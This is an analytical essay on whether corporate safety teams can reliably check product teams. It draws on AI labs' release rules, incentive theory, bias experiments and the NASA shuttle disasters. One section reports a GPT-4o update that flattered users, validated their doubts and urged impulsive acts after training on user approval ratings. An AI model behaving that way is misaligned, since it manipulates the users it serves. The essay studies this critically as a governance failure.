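# Can a safety function be a reliable check inside a firm with opposing product incentives?

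## What a safety function is and what would make it reliable

A safety function is the group of people in a firm whose job is to judge whether its activities are safe, and sometimes to stop them if they aren't. Chemical manufacturers, aircraft makers, railways and AI companies employ such people, and banks employ their counterparts for financial risk. Their employer usually earns its money from the activities they judge, so how far anyone should rely on their judgment is an open question.

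An imaginary AI company plans to release a new model on Tuesday. On the Friday before, an employee who tests models for dangerous abilities finds that a trick that takes an afternoon to learn gets past the filters meant to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. The tester is unsure how serious this is, and two more weeks of work would probably settle it. But the company has promised customers the date, a rival released a comparable model last month, and each week of delay would cost several million dollars in sales. The tester's manager reports to the executive who made the promise. The model could still go out on Tuesday without anyone being dishonest. The tester may decide the trick is too obscure to mention, the manager may pass on a milder version of the warning, or the executive may hear all of it and think the risk is worth taking.

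### Roles and powers

The product team builds, improves and ships the product, and the firm judges the team by the product's success. It is usually called the "production team" in writing about factories and oil rigs. Some firms put their safety reviewers inside this team and others keep them separate, and much of the argument about safety functions is about that choice.

Independence is the degree to which reviewers' pay, careers, budget and reporting line are outside the control of the people they review. A firm can grant one part of it without the rest, so a reviewer with a separate boss may still get a smaller bonus if a launch is delayed. The reporting line is the chain of superiors to whom a person answers and through whom a warning must pass. In the example, it runs from the tester through the manager to the executive who has the most to lose from a delay.

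A veto is the power to stop a release, whereas an adviser can only recommend against it. In practice the difference can mostly disappear, because a chief executive may always follow the advice, or the holder of the veto may expect to be fired for using it. A waiver is formal permission to release a product that has not met a safety requirement. Waivers can be reasonable, since rules written for one product often fit the next one poorly, and a firm that could never grant exceptions would soon start ignoring its rules. But if the executive who promised the release date can also sign the waiver, the firm will meet the requirement only when doing so is easy.

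Many large firms divide this work according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020 from the older "three lines of defence". The first line is the people who run the business and so create its risks. In the example, these are the engineers who build the model and fit its filters. The second line oversees and challenges the first, as the tester's group does when it sets the tests a model must pass and examines the results. The third line is internal audit, which might check some months later whether the tests took place as the company's rules require and whether anyone overrode them.

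A safety function normally belongs to the second line, while internal audit, the third line, is more independent. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes auditors who report directly to the board and give it independent assurance about how the firm governs itself and controls its risks. Listed companies, financial firms and public bodies routinely have internal audit. But the firm pays all three lines, and an auditor who works to an annual plan will not be there to check a decision made at short notice.

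### Noticing, reporting and stopping

A check works only if the reviewers notice the hazard and report it to someone who can act, and that person then stops or changes the release. This breakdown is a way to organize the analysis, not an established model, and the figures that follow are invented to show how it works.

Suppose that a product does contain a serious hazard. The reviewers have a 0.8 chance of noticing it. If they notice it, there is a 0.7 chance that they report it, undiluted, to someone with the power to act. If they do report it, there is a 0.6 chance that this person stops or changes the release. The chance that the check works is the product of the three:

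0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336

Each step succeeds more often than it fails, but the firm catches only about a third of its serious hazards. Of every hundred, 20 go unnoticed, 24 are noticed by a reviewer but never reach a decision-maker, and about 22 reach a decision-maker who goes ahead anyway. An inquiry into any single failure would find one broken step and recommend fixing it, which would leave most of the problem in place. Even if reviewers noticed every hazard, the firm would catch only 42% of them.

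Reforms are also awkward because they tend to change more than one factor. Suppose the company moves its testers out of the product team and into their own department. They no longer answer to the executive who promised the date, so the chance of a frank report rises from 0.7 to 0.9. But they also miss the daily conversations in which engineers mention what worries them, so the chance of noticing a problem falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The total is now 0.324, slightly worse than before, although the safety function looks more independent on the organisation chart. Moving reviewers deeper into the product team could have the opposite effect, raising noticing to 0.95 but lowering reporting to 0.5, for a total of 0.285. With other inputs, either reform could look good. Which factors a reform changes, and by how much, is an empirical question, and people who disagree about the remedy are often disagreeing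 about that.

The arithmetic oversimplifies in some respects. It treats the chances as fixed, but a tester who has seen two warnings overruled will probably be slower to send a third and may not look as hard, so weakness at the last step also weakens the earlier ones. It ignores false alarms, so reviewers who blocked every release would score 1.0, even though the firm would be right to remove them. It also leaves out hazards that engineers remove beforehand because they expect a strict review, which may be a large part of what a good safety function achieves.

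The word "reliable" also needs a definition. On most days a delay costs the firm little. A minor update can wait a week, and the executive has no strong reason to resist. Suppose that on such days the chances of reporting and of stopping are both 0.95, so that the check works 72 percent of the time. If 19 hazards in 20 turn up on ordinary days and the twentieth on a day like the one in the example, the firm's overall rate is about 70 percent. That rate could make the check look reliable, even though it still works only 34 percent of the time on the expensive day.

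A safety function is reliable if it works when stopping a release would be very costly to the firm. When stopping would cost little, the firm hardly needs a separate check, because the product team has little to lose by being careful. The costly cases are plausibly also the dangerous ones, since the release with the most money at stake is often the newest and most capable product, which the firm knows least about. These cases are rare, so a long record of smooth reviews is weak evidence of how the function would perform in them.

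### Who reviews and who decides at three AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules for deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release.

At OpenAI the reviewing body is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test new models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in AI self-improvement. The group reads the results, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a designee decides. The group advises the same leadership that appoints its chair and appoints its members to one-year terms. Leadership may also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", in the framework's word.

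OpenAI's board holds the closest thing to a veto. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until the company has resolved the safety concerns. The board can also reverse management's decisions. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a commitment that directors would consider only OpenAI's mission, not its profits, when making decisions on safety and security.

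These rules may be about to change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, refers to them for deployment decisions. But in August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On September 1 OpenAI was still applying the framework's thresholds to its new model, Astra (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). It is also unclear who now does the groundwork. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

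Anthropic gives the decision to two people. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, internal experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models every three to six months, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release. The officer's duties include approving the relevant release decisions, which is closer to a veto inside management than anything in OpenAI's rules. It is hard to tell how much closer, because the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two and no protection for the officer's tenure. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up that has no financial stake in the company, normally learn of the decision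 afterwards.

Google DeepMind's arrangements are the hardest to make out. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that has reached one of the listed danger levels may go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. The framework does not identify that function. It is presumably the Launch Review forum, which approves the company's model releases according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), but neither document lists the forum's members or states whom they answer to. A council of senior managers and Alphabet directors advises on longer-term risks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April revision, rightly calls the new governance section thin, since it is a single paragraph that names no office.

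The three companies have different rules for what happens when a rival has already released something similar, which is when delay would hurt the business most. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection, provided that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI publicly acknowledges it, and that its own safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind counts the presence of similar, poorly protected models as one reason to regard the added risk of its own release as low. Anthropic accepts the same kind of argument, but if that argument plays a major role in the case for going ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Only Anthropic's rule moves the decision further from management as competitive pressure grows.

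The written rules for reporting, the middle step, are more detailed than one might expect. Anthropic promises staff a choice of who receives a report that the company has broken its policy. The choices include at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a board member if the report concerns that officer. Anthropic also commits to showing the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, who can then object. OpenAI (2026) bans retaliation against employees who raise concerns and runs a 24-hour anonymous hotline, but its confidentiality agreements still forbid staff to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. Both sets of rules let employees raise a warning without going through a manager who has a deadline to meet. The rules alone don't establish whether employees trust these channels or how well the channels have worked under pressure.

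Both companies have also begun to let outsiders examine their work. Anthropic must obtain an external review when it has a model capable of automating AI research and has cut important material from the public version of its Risk Report. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These organisations are outside assessors, meaning people or bodies that examine a firm's products or safety practices but are not employed by the firm.

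### Three views on the remedy

Some people want a safety function to have its own reporting line, budget and power to stop a release, because they expect reviewers who answer to the product team to eventually give in to it. Others want to build safety into delivery. They argue that only people close to the design notice hazards while they are still easy to fix, and that a separate department leads everyone else to treat safety as someone else's job. A third group doubts that any internal arrangement can work when following the reviewers' advice would be expensive, unless a regulator, court, insurer or outside assessor imposes consequences on the firm for overruling them.

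## The argument that product teams make poor safety reviewers

The case for separate reviewers starts from the claim that the people who build a product are the wrong people to judge whether it is safe. The claim depends on what those people are trying to achieve, not on their being careless or greedy.

A product team works towards a goal such as higher revenue or a cheaper service. Even if every decision it makes advances that goal, some will make the product safer and others will make it more dangerous, because the team does not choose them for their effect on safety. Safety is therefore uncorrelated with optimising the product. A safety team is not hired to cut costs or ship products, and its advice will sometimes save the firm money and sometimes cost it a lot. The two teams' goals are orthogonal in the sense that progress towards one does not bring the other any closer. A product team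 cannot simply adopt the safety team's goal, because a rival that had not done so would develop faster and overtake it. The conclusion is that the qualities that make a team good at optimising a product make it bad at reviewing the product's safety.

That is a stronger claim than the first premise supports. A team whose goal is unrelated to safety has no reason either to avoid danger or to seek it out.

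### Neglect and bias

Suppose a team has 100 candidate releases, 10 of them unsafe, and ships the 20 that score highest on engagement, meaning how much people use the product. If engagement is unrelated to safety, about 2 of those 20, or 10 percent, will be unsafe. The team would expect the same result from choosing at random, so its selection neglects safety but isn't biased against it.

Now suppose that the risky features are also the attractive ones. An assistant that never refuses a request may well please more users than one that sometimes does. If engagement scores follow a bell curve and unsafe candidates score one standard deviation higher on average than safe ones, about 5 of the top 20 are unsafe. If the team ships only the top 5, about 2 of them are unsafe. Risky features can also lower engagement, since customers tend to abandon a product that hurts them.

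| Average engagement score of unsafe candidates | Unsafe share if the team ships 20 of 100 | Unsafe share if the team ships 5 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as safe candidates | 10% | 10% |
| One standard deviation higher | 26% | 40% |
| One standard deviation lower | 2% | 1% |

The argument depends on the middle row, the only one in which a team that is better at optimising makes a more dangerous selection. In the bottom row, the product team is an excellent safety filter without trying to be. The argument therefore requires a further premise, that safety often means giving up something the product team cares about.

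The premise that safety conflicts with product goals seems true of many hazards but not all. A safety test can delay a launch, and a filter can make a product less useful by blocking harmless requests along with harmful ones. The conflict is much weaker when the harm falls quickly on paying customers, who complain or leave. The premise is therefore most plausible where harm is slow or rare, or where it falls on people who never bought the product. Much of what AI companies test for fits this description. If a customer uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital bears the harm and the company's engagement figures don't change.

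Neglect and bias also call for different remedies. A team that merely neglects safety may only need a request to review it, a checklist and enough time. A biased team will tend to reach the wrong answer even when it does the review, which is a reason to have other people do it.

### Paying for what the firm can count

Even a team that knows it should look for hazards, and wants to, may do little of it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains this without assuming ill will. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but hardly measure curiosity or creative thinking, so critics feared that teachers would drill the basics and neglect the rest.

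In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. Call the effort on the measured task t₁ and the effort on the unmeasured task t₂. For a product team, t₁ might be work on features that raise usage, and t₂ a search for ways the product could do harm. The employer benefits from both but observes only

x = t₁ + ε

where ε is random error with variance σ². It pays a fixed wage plus a commission of α₁ for each unit of x. Effort has a private cost to the worker, C(t₁, t₂), and the worker chooses the mix that leaves them best off. Holmstrom and Milgrom don't assume that people dislike all work. Their worker will do some of the unmeasured task for nothing, as many teachers would.

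The commission that serves employer and worker best, taken together, is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from one more unit of effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, and r is the worker's dislike of risk. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how fast each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how fast one task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of the other. The denominator accounts for the risk that tying pay to a noisy measure adds to a worker's income, so noisier measures justify smaller commissions. The numerator is the part that matters for safety. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort that the commission draws out, and the employer loses B₂ on every unit dropped.

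As an invented example, suppose the measure is perfect, so that σ² is zero and the denominator is 1, and that B₁ and B₂ are both 10. If the two tasks don't compete for the worker's energy, the ratio is 0 and the best commission is 10, the full value of the work. If each extra unit of feature work displaces half a unit of safety work, the best commission falls to 5. With the same displacement but safety work worth 25 a unit, the best commission is −2.5, so the firm should pay the team less the more usage it generates, which few firms are likely to try.

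Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a flat wage is the best contract when a worker's effort is fully interchangeable between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and the job is worthless without some of the unmeasured work. In that case, any commission, however small, moves all of the effort to the measured task. A firm could apply this by no longer rewarding product teams for launches and usage, but it would lose the extra product work those rewards produced.

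The paper's result on job design offers a way to keep those rewards. Suppose an employer divides many small tasks between two identical workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that no task should be the joint responsibility of both. One worker should take all the tasks that are easiest to measure, work harder and earn strong commissions, while the other takes all the tasks that are hardest to measure, with a lighter load and weaker commissions. Because the workers are identical, the result doesn't depend on differences in talent or temperament. At an AI company, this would mean giving engineers bonuses tied to usage and safety reviewers steady salaries that don't depend on the launch date.

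This is a real but narrow argument for separation. The model assumes that an employer can divide tasks as it likes, but Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that employers can't always separate maintaining quality from producing output. An engineer who makes a product safer by writing better code can't hand that work to another department. The model also deals only with effort. Its second worker does the hard-to-measure tasks, whereas a safety reviewer has to judge a colleague's work, report unwelcome findings and persuade someone to act on them. The paper's supporting evidence is about ordinary pay and employment, such as the finding that electronics firms tended to use their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure, and none of it concerns hazards.

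### Judging evidence with a side to defend

More effort won't help much if the people examining the evidence interpret it in their own favor. Researchers have tested for this bias many times with mock lawsuits, which let both sides read exactly the same file.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, paired 98 business students as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 claim over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence and knew that the other had too. Before negotiating, the students guessed how much a judge with the same file had awarded, and close guesses earned them money or points towards their grade. The judge had awarded $30,560. Among pairs who received no further instructions, the plaintiff guessed an average of $21,783 more than the defendant. Of these pairs, 35 percent failed to settle within half an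 hour, although every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, which reduced the payoffs used to set their grades.

A plaintiff may give a high figure out of optimism about the coming negotiation, without having misread the file. An earlier experiment, published in 1995, used the same lawsuit to test for this. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) explains that some participants learned their side before reading the file, while others learned it only after reading the file and making their guesses. Those who knew their side from the start settled less often, which suggests that the role affected how they read. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found a substantially smaller effect in the same direction. They count the replication as a success, although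 their own statistical analysis shifted most of the credibility to there being no effect. The size of the original result is best treated with caution.

A person doesn't need money at stake to lean towards a side. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports a classroom exercise in which 391 law students acted out a Supreme Court argument about insider trading. They were randomly assigned to be the government's lawyers, the defendant's lawyers or judges. Over half of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, against fewer than a fifth of the defendant's lawyers, and the judges fell in between. Most of the students had known their role for 40 minutes or less. Students in one class had known for five days and were, if anything, less biased, though they had also read a longer account of the case. Reminding some students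 that they should now answer as neutral observers had no detectable effect.

Unlike lawyers, whose job is to take sides, reviewers are supposed to be fair. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an unpublished study in which participants investigated a university cheating case on behalf of either the university or the student. They were told to be fair and objective, but they still favoured the side they worked for.

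Auditors are an even closer match, since they check a client's work and depend on the client for business. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five problems that accounting rules did not clearly resolve. Some auditors read that the company had hired them, and others that an outside investor had. The company's auditors approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, and the investor's auditors 21 percent. Years of experience made no difference. The gap is modest, but these auditors had unusual reasons to be strict. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

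Moore and colleagues then looked at what such people privately believe. They put 112 volunteers into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, to negotiate the sale of a company. A panel of experts had valued the company at $14 million. Each agent gave the experimenter a confidential valuation and earned a bonus if it was close to the experts' figure. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role might have affected their valuations, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

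The experiment also varied how the agents were paid. Some received a fixed fee, some received a payment that depended on the price, and some could hope for future business from their principal. These differences had no significant effect on the agents' private valuations. If that holds generally, a flat salary won't be enough to make a reviewer impartial while the reviewer still feels part of the product team. But the experiment had only 56 agents across six groups, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

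*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for how conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their noticing. Even an honest reviewer's assurance that they were objective is therefore weak evidence that they were.

One finding complicates the case for moving reviewers elsewhere. Some of the students in the motorcycle experiment had to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing the award. The gap between the two sides' guesses fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 percent to 4 percent. Telling people about the bias had not helped in earlier work because, as Babcock and colleagues report, they expected their opponent to show it and thought themselves immune. A firm could borrow the exercise with little effort, and without moving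 anyone to another department, by having the product team write the case against its own release. No one knows whether it would work as well on a team that has spent a year on the product, and the students may partly have been giving the experimenters what they seemed to want.

None of these participants had built what they were judging or faced serious consequences for misjudging a hazard, so the experiments are better evidence that product teams will lean towards release than of how far they will lean. The auditors' problems were deliberately ambiguous, which suggests that the bias will be worst when the evidence is unclear, because a reviewer has less freedom to misread a test that a product has plainly failed.

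### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter its users. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

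The problem began in a stage of training that scores the model's answers with a set of reward signals and makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This change and several others had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), as reproduced in a forum post, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Much as with teachers' pay, rewarding users' immediate approval, which is easy to count, displaced the harder-to-count goal of their longer-term good.

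The update then went through review. Results from automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The group seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. No test in the review measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model.

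OpenAI also has experienced model designers talk to each new version at length, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly identified flattery as the problem. The company had to weigh their vague unease against good figures, and it launched because the trial users had responded well. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," OpenAI wrote a week later. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

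The check failed a little at each step. The testers half noticed the hazard but described it only as a feeling, and the people who made the decision gave that feeling too little weight. This happened even though a week's delay would probably have done OpenAI little harm. The company had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not planned to announce it.

The case shows neglect by product teams more clearly than bias. OpenAI had not built a test for a risk its own staff had been discussing. The hazard also raised the figures OpenAI used to judge the product, as in the middle row of the table above. But OpenAI doesn't identify who made the decision to launch or what they stood to gain. An impartial outsider with strong test results in favor of launching and a hunch against it might have made the same decision.

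Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user figures looked good. It also said that it would:

- add tests for flattery to the review and give hands-on testers more weight in the final decision;
- let some users opt in to try certain versions before launch;
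- announce even minor updates and explain their known limitations.

These changes affect what the decision-makers look at but leave the same people making the decisions. A test for flattery is useful because it measures a hazard that previously went unmeasured, but it won't catch the next hazard that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI's promise to act on testers' unease matters more for catching such hazards, and it will be harder to keep when the release is a flagship model than when it is a minor update.

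### The objection that builders know the product best

Builders know which parts of the product and which tests they rushed, and this is a main reason for wanting safety work inside product teams. The GPT-4o episode gives some support to that case, since the people who sensed that something was wrong were model designers.

The experiments can't settle whether product teams make worse safety reviewers than outsiders, because they gave both sides the same information. In a firm, some of what the builders know isn't written down, so reviewers from outside the team may be franker and still catch fewer hazards. The auditors' eight-point gap suggests that professionals' bias may be modest, but accounting puzzles are a poor guide to how people review dangerous products.

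The objection is a reason to ask builders for information, which a firm can do without letting them decide. The experienced auditors showed that knowing a subject well does not prevent people from taking sides. But in most of these experiments chance decided which side a person was on, and the same kinds of people leaned in opposite directions depending on the side they were given. The evidence therefore does not support the idea that good builders are by nature bad reviewers. An engineer who judges their own release poorly might judge another team's well. Exchanging reviewers between product teams would preserve technical skill, though not knowledge of the particular design. It would also create a new temptation to be lenient, because the engineer whose work is under review may later review the reviewer's work.

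A weaker version of the argument holds up well. Product teams will tend to neglect hazards that don't affect how the firm judges the teams' work, and they will lean towards release when safety is expensive and the evidence is unclear. That is a good reason to give someone else the final decision on such releases, but not to exclude product teams from the review. An in-house safety department wouldn't necessarily be impartial either. The auditors were more lenient when the company they were checking had hired them, and a safety department works for the same company as the product team.

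## How incentives move an organisation away from safe practice

Each of the experiments on bias tested a single judgement, but a firm makes thousands of decisions, and each one affects how people make the next. Drift is gradual movement away from safe practice through small steps that each seem reasonable at the time. Deadlines, costs, revenue and rivals all influence everyday decisions, and this production pressure makes most of those steps go in the same direction.

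### The boundary nobody can see

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured work as a space with three boundaries: the point at which the firm goes bankrupt, the most work staff will put up with, and the limit of safe performance. Managers ask for efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways to do the job to keep their load bearable. Both responses move the work towards the limit of safe performance.

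An organisation can drift away from safe practice without anyone intending it. Staff vary how they work from day to day, and Rasmussen compares these variations to the random jostling of molecules in a gas. People keep the variations that save money or effort, so the usual way of working shifts over the years. This shift could stop short of the limit of safe practice if everyone knew where that limit was. As Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) points out, nobody knows exactly, which is why Rasmussen's diagram has a second line for where people believe it to be.

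Good engineering can make the limit even harder to see. Hazardous plants have several layers of protection, so a worker who skips one check usually sees nothing go wrong. If four independent checks each miss one hazard in ten, one in 10,000 gets past all of them. A department that drops one check may reason that one in 1,000 is still acceptable. But if a second department has quietly dropped another, the true figure is one in 100. Neither department can tell how safe its shortcut is without knowing about the other's.

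Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Extra equipment, overloaded trucks and too many passengers had made the ship less stable, while time pressure and a move to a different port had changed how the crew docked. Different people had made these decisions at different times, most of them to save money in their own part of the business. Rasmussen concludes that if the crew had avoided the final mistake, another would probably have caused an accident later.

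He is sceptical of two common remedies. If a firm widens the safety margin, people tend to adapt and use up the extra room. Safety campaigns counter cost pressure, but only while they last. He prefers to show people where the limit is and let them practise working near it. This is good advice where someone can measure the limit, as with the load a ship can carry, but it is much harder to follow with a new technology whose dangers are still uncertain.

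### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. The O-rings had shown damage for years. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold would make the seals less reliable. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they advised against launching below 53°F, but managers went ahead.

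The official inquiry into the Challenger disaster blamed flawed decision-making. It said that managers at NASA and Thiokol "came to accept" the problem with the booster seals "as unavoidable and an acceptable flight risk" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 1986). In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) says she began with much the same view. She chose the three most controversial cases of alleged rule-breaking to study in detail. More than a year into the project, she found that NASA's rules had allowed all three.

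Vaughan then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985 and found a sequence that kept repeating:

1. Engineers found unexpected damage and treated it as a sign of danger.
2. NASA officially acknowledged the danger.
3. Engineers analysed the evidence.
4. NASA officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew.

The first acceptance set a numerical standard for tolerable damage. After the next flight returned safely, engineers judged later damage against that standard instead of against the original design. If a team accepts up to 10 percent more damage than last time, ten decisions can multiply the damage it tolerates by 2.6 without anyone approving an increase of that size.

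Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People inside an organisation come to regard as normal what outsiders would see as a departure from safe practice. Their standard moves along with their behaviour, so they aren't knowingly breaking a rule. She attributed Challenger to "mistake, not misconduct".

The pattern of the damage helped to hide the danger. Sometimes several undamaged flights followed a damaged one, which suggested that a repair had worked. Some damage seemed to come from an event that was unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, people found its regularity reassuring.

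Incentives affected which problems got attention. The manager of the booster project told Vaughan that he spent far more time on the parachutes that brought used boosters down to the sea than on the O-rings. If a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA lost expensive equipment, whereas damaged O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences". This is another example of the unmeasured task problem, although here everybody knew about the neglected task.

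Reviewers further from the work did not notice that the standard had moved. Vaughan's *System Effects* attributes this to what she calls structural secrecy, in which an organisation's structure, and overseers' dependence on others for information, can hide how serious a problem is without anyone deliberately concealing it. Everyone at NASA with a role in the decision knew about the O-ring damage, but senior reviewers relied on the project's own engineers to tell them what it meant. At the lowest level of review, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the time the material reached the top, it had been cut to two pages and ten minutes, and no longer included the doubts. NASA's internal safety staff could not run their own tests to challenge the project's conclusions.

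The inquiry and Vaughan agree on the most important fact, that NASA tolerated more and more damage, but they differ on whether people knew they were gambling. Vaughan has strong evidence that they didn't, because the engineers who opposed the final launch had prepared the earlier analyses that found the damage acceptable. Those engineers still objected on the final night, but years of accepted damage had made their case harder to prove, and managers overruled them. Their rank also made it harder to press the objection. One engineer later told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but added, "I'm not of that grade structure or anything".

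### The loops behind the loss of Columbia

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) tried to explain why NASA had grown less careful. They drew causal loops, which are diagrams of how a change in one thing leads to changes in others that eventually affect the first.

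In one feedback loop, outside pressure leads NASA to launch more often. When it meets its targets, politicians and managers expect more, and the pressure grows. This can continue only until the agency reaches the limit of what its people and equipment can do.

Complacency creates another feedback loop. Safety staff find problems and engineers fix them, so the programme starts to look safe. Managers, already under budget pressure, then see less need for safety work and cut it. Risk rises, but an accident may not happen for years. In the meantime, the cuts seem harmless, which makes further cuts easier to justify.

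Cuts to safety effort lead to accidents only after a delay. *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, by Marais and Leveson, compares such delays to steering a heavy ship in a narrow channel. The ship doesn't respond at once, so the helmsman turns the rudder further, and by the time the ship responds it is heading for the opposite bank. An organisation that judges its safety effort by recent accidents will make the same kind of error, cutting for too long after risk starts to rise and restoring the effort only after a disaster.

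Dulac and colleagues turned their diagram into a simple computer model, which oscillated. As the programme came to seem safe, safety effort fell and risk rose unnoticed. Their main surprising finding was that NASA should examine safety most carefully when the programme looks most successful. Managers are inclined to do the opposite, since a programme with a good record is an obvious place to save money.

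NASA's history fits the model fairly well. Vaughan recounts that the agency hired more safety staff after Challenger, then cut them again as budgets tightened and successful flights accumulated. But the fit isn't an independent test, because the researchers drew the loops after Columbia to explain it, so the model was bound to produce something like the history that inspired it. The model does show that these few ordinary pressures are enough to raise risk, even if no one is reckless.

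### Why quiet years teach so little

A long run of safe launches, which a manager might cite as evidence of safety, is very weak evidence when accidents are rare. If each launch has a 1 percent chance of disaster, the chance of 20 safe launches in a row is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent. If the risk is 2 percent, the chance is still about 67 percent.

| Risk per launch | 20 safe launches | 24 safe launches | 100 safe launches |
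|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 2% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| 4% | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.02 |

If someone starts out thinking that a 1 percent and a 2 percent risk of an accident per launch are equally likely, 20 safe launches should make them think the lower risk only slightly more likely, at 55 percent to 45. It would take about 227 safe launches in a row to make the record ten times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one. Even at the lower risk, a programme would have only a one in ten chance of getting that far without an accident.

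The Challenger disaster came after 24 shuttle launches without one. A programme with a 4 percent risk of disaster on each flight would have more than a one in three chance of completing 24 flights safely.

Suppose a firm cuts its safety staff and this doubles the risk per launch from 1 percent to 2 percent. There is still about a two-in-three chance that the next 20 launches will all go well. If they do, the manager who made the cut will have saved money, may have won a promotion, and will honestly believe that the staff weren't needed. A firm can measure performance within months, but it observes safety only indirectly and over many years. *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* (Marais, 2005) traces much of the apparent conflict between performance and safety to this difference in timing.

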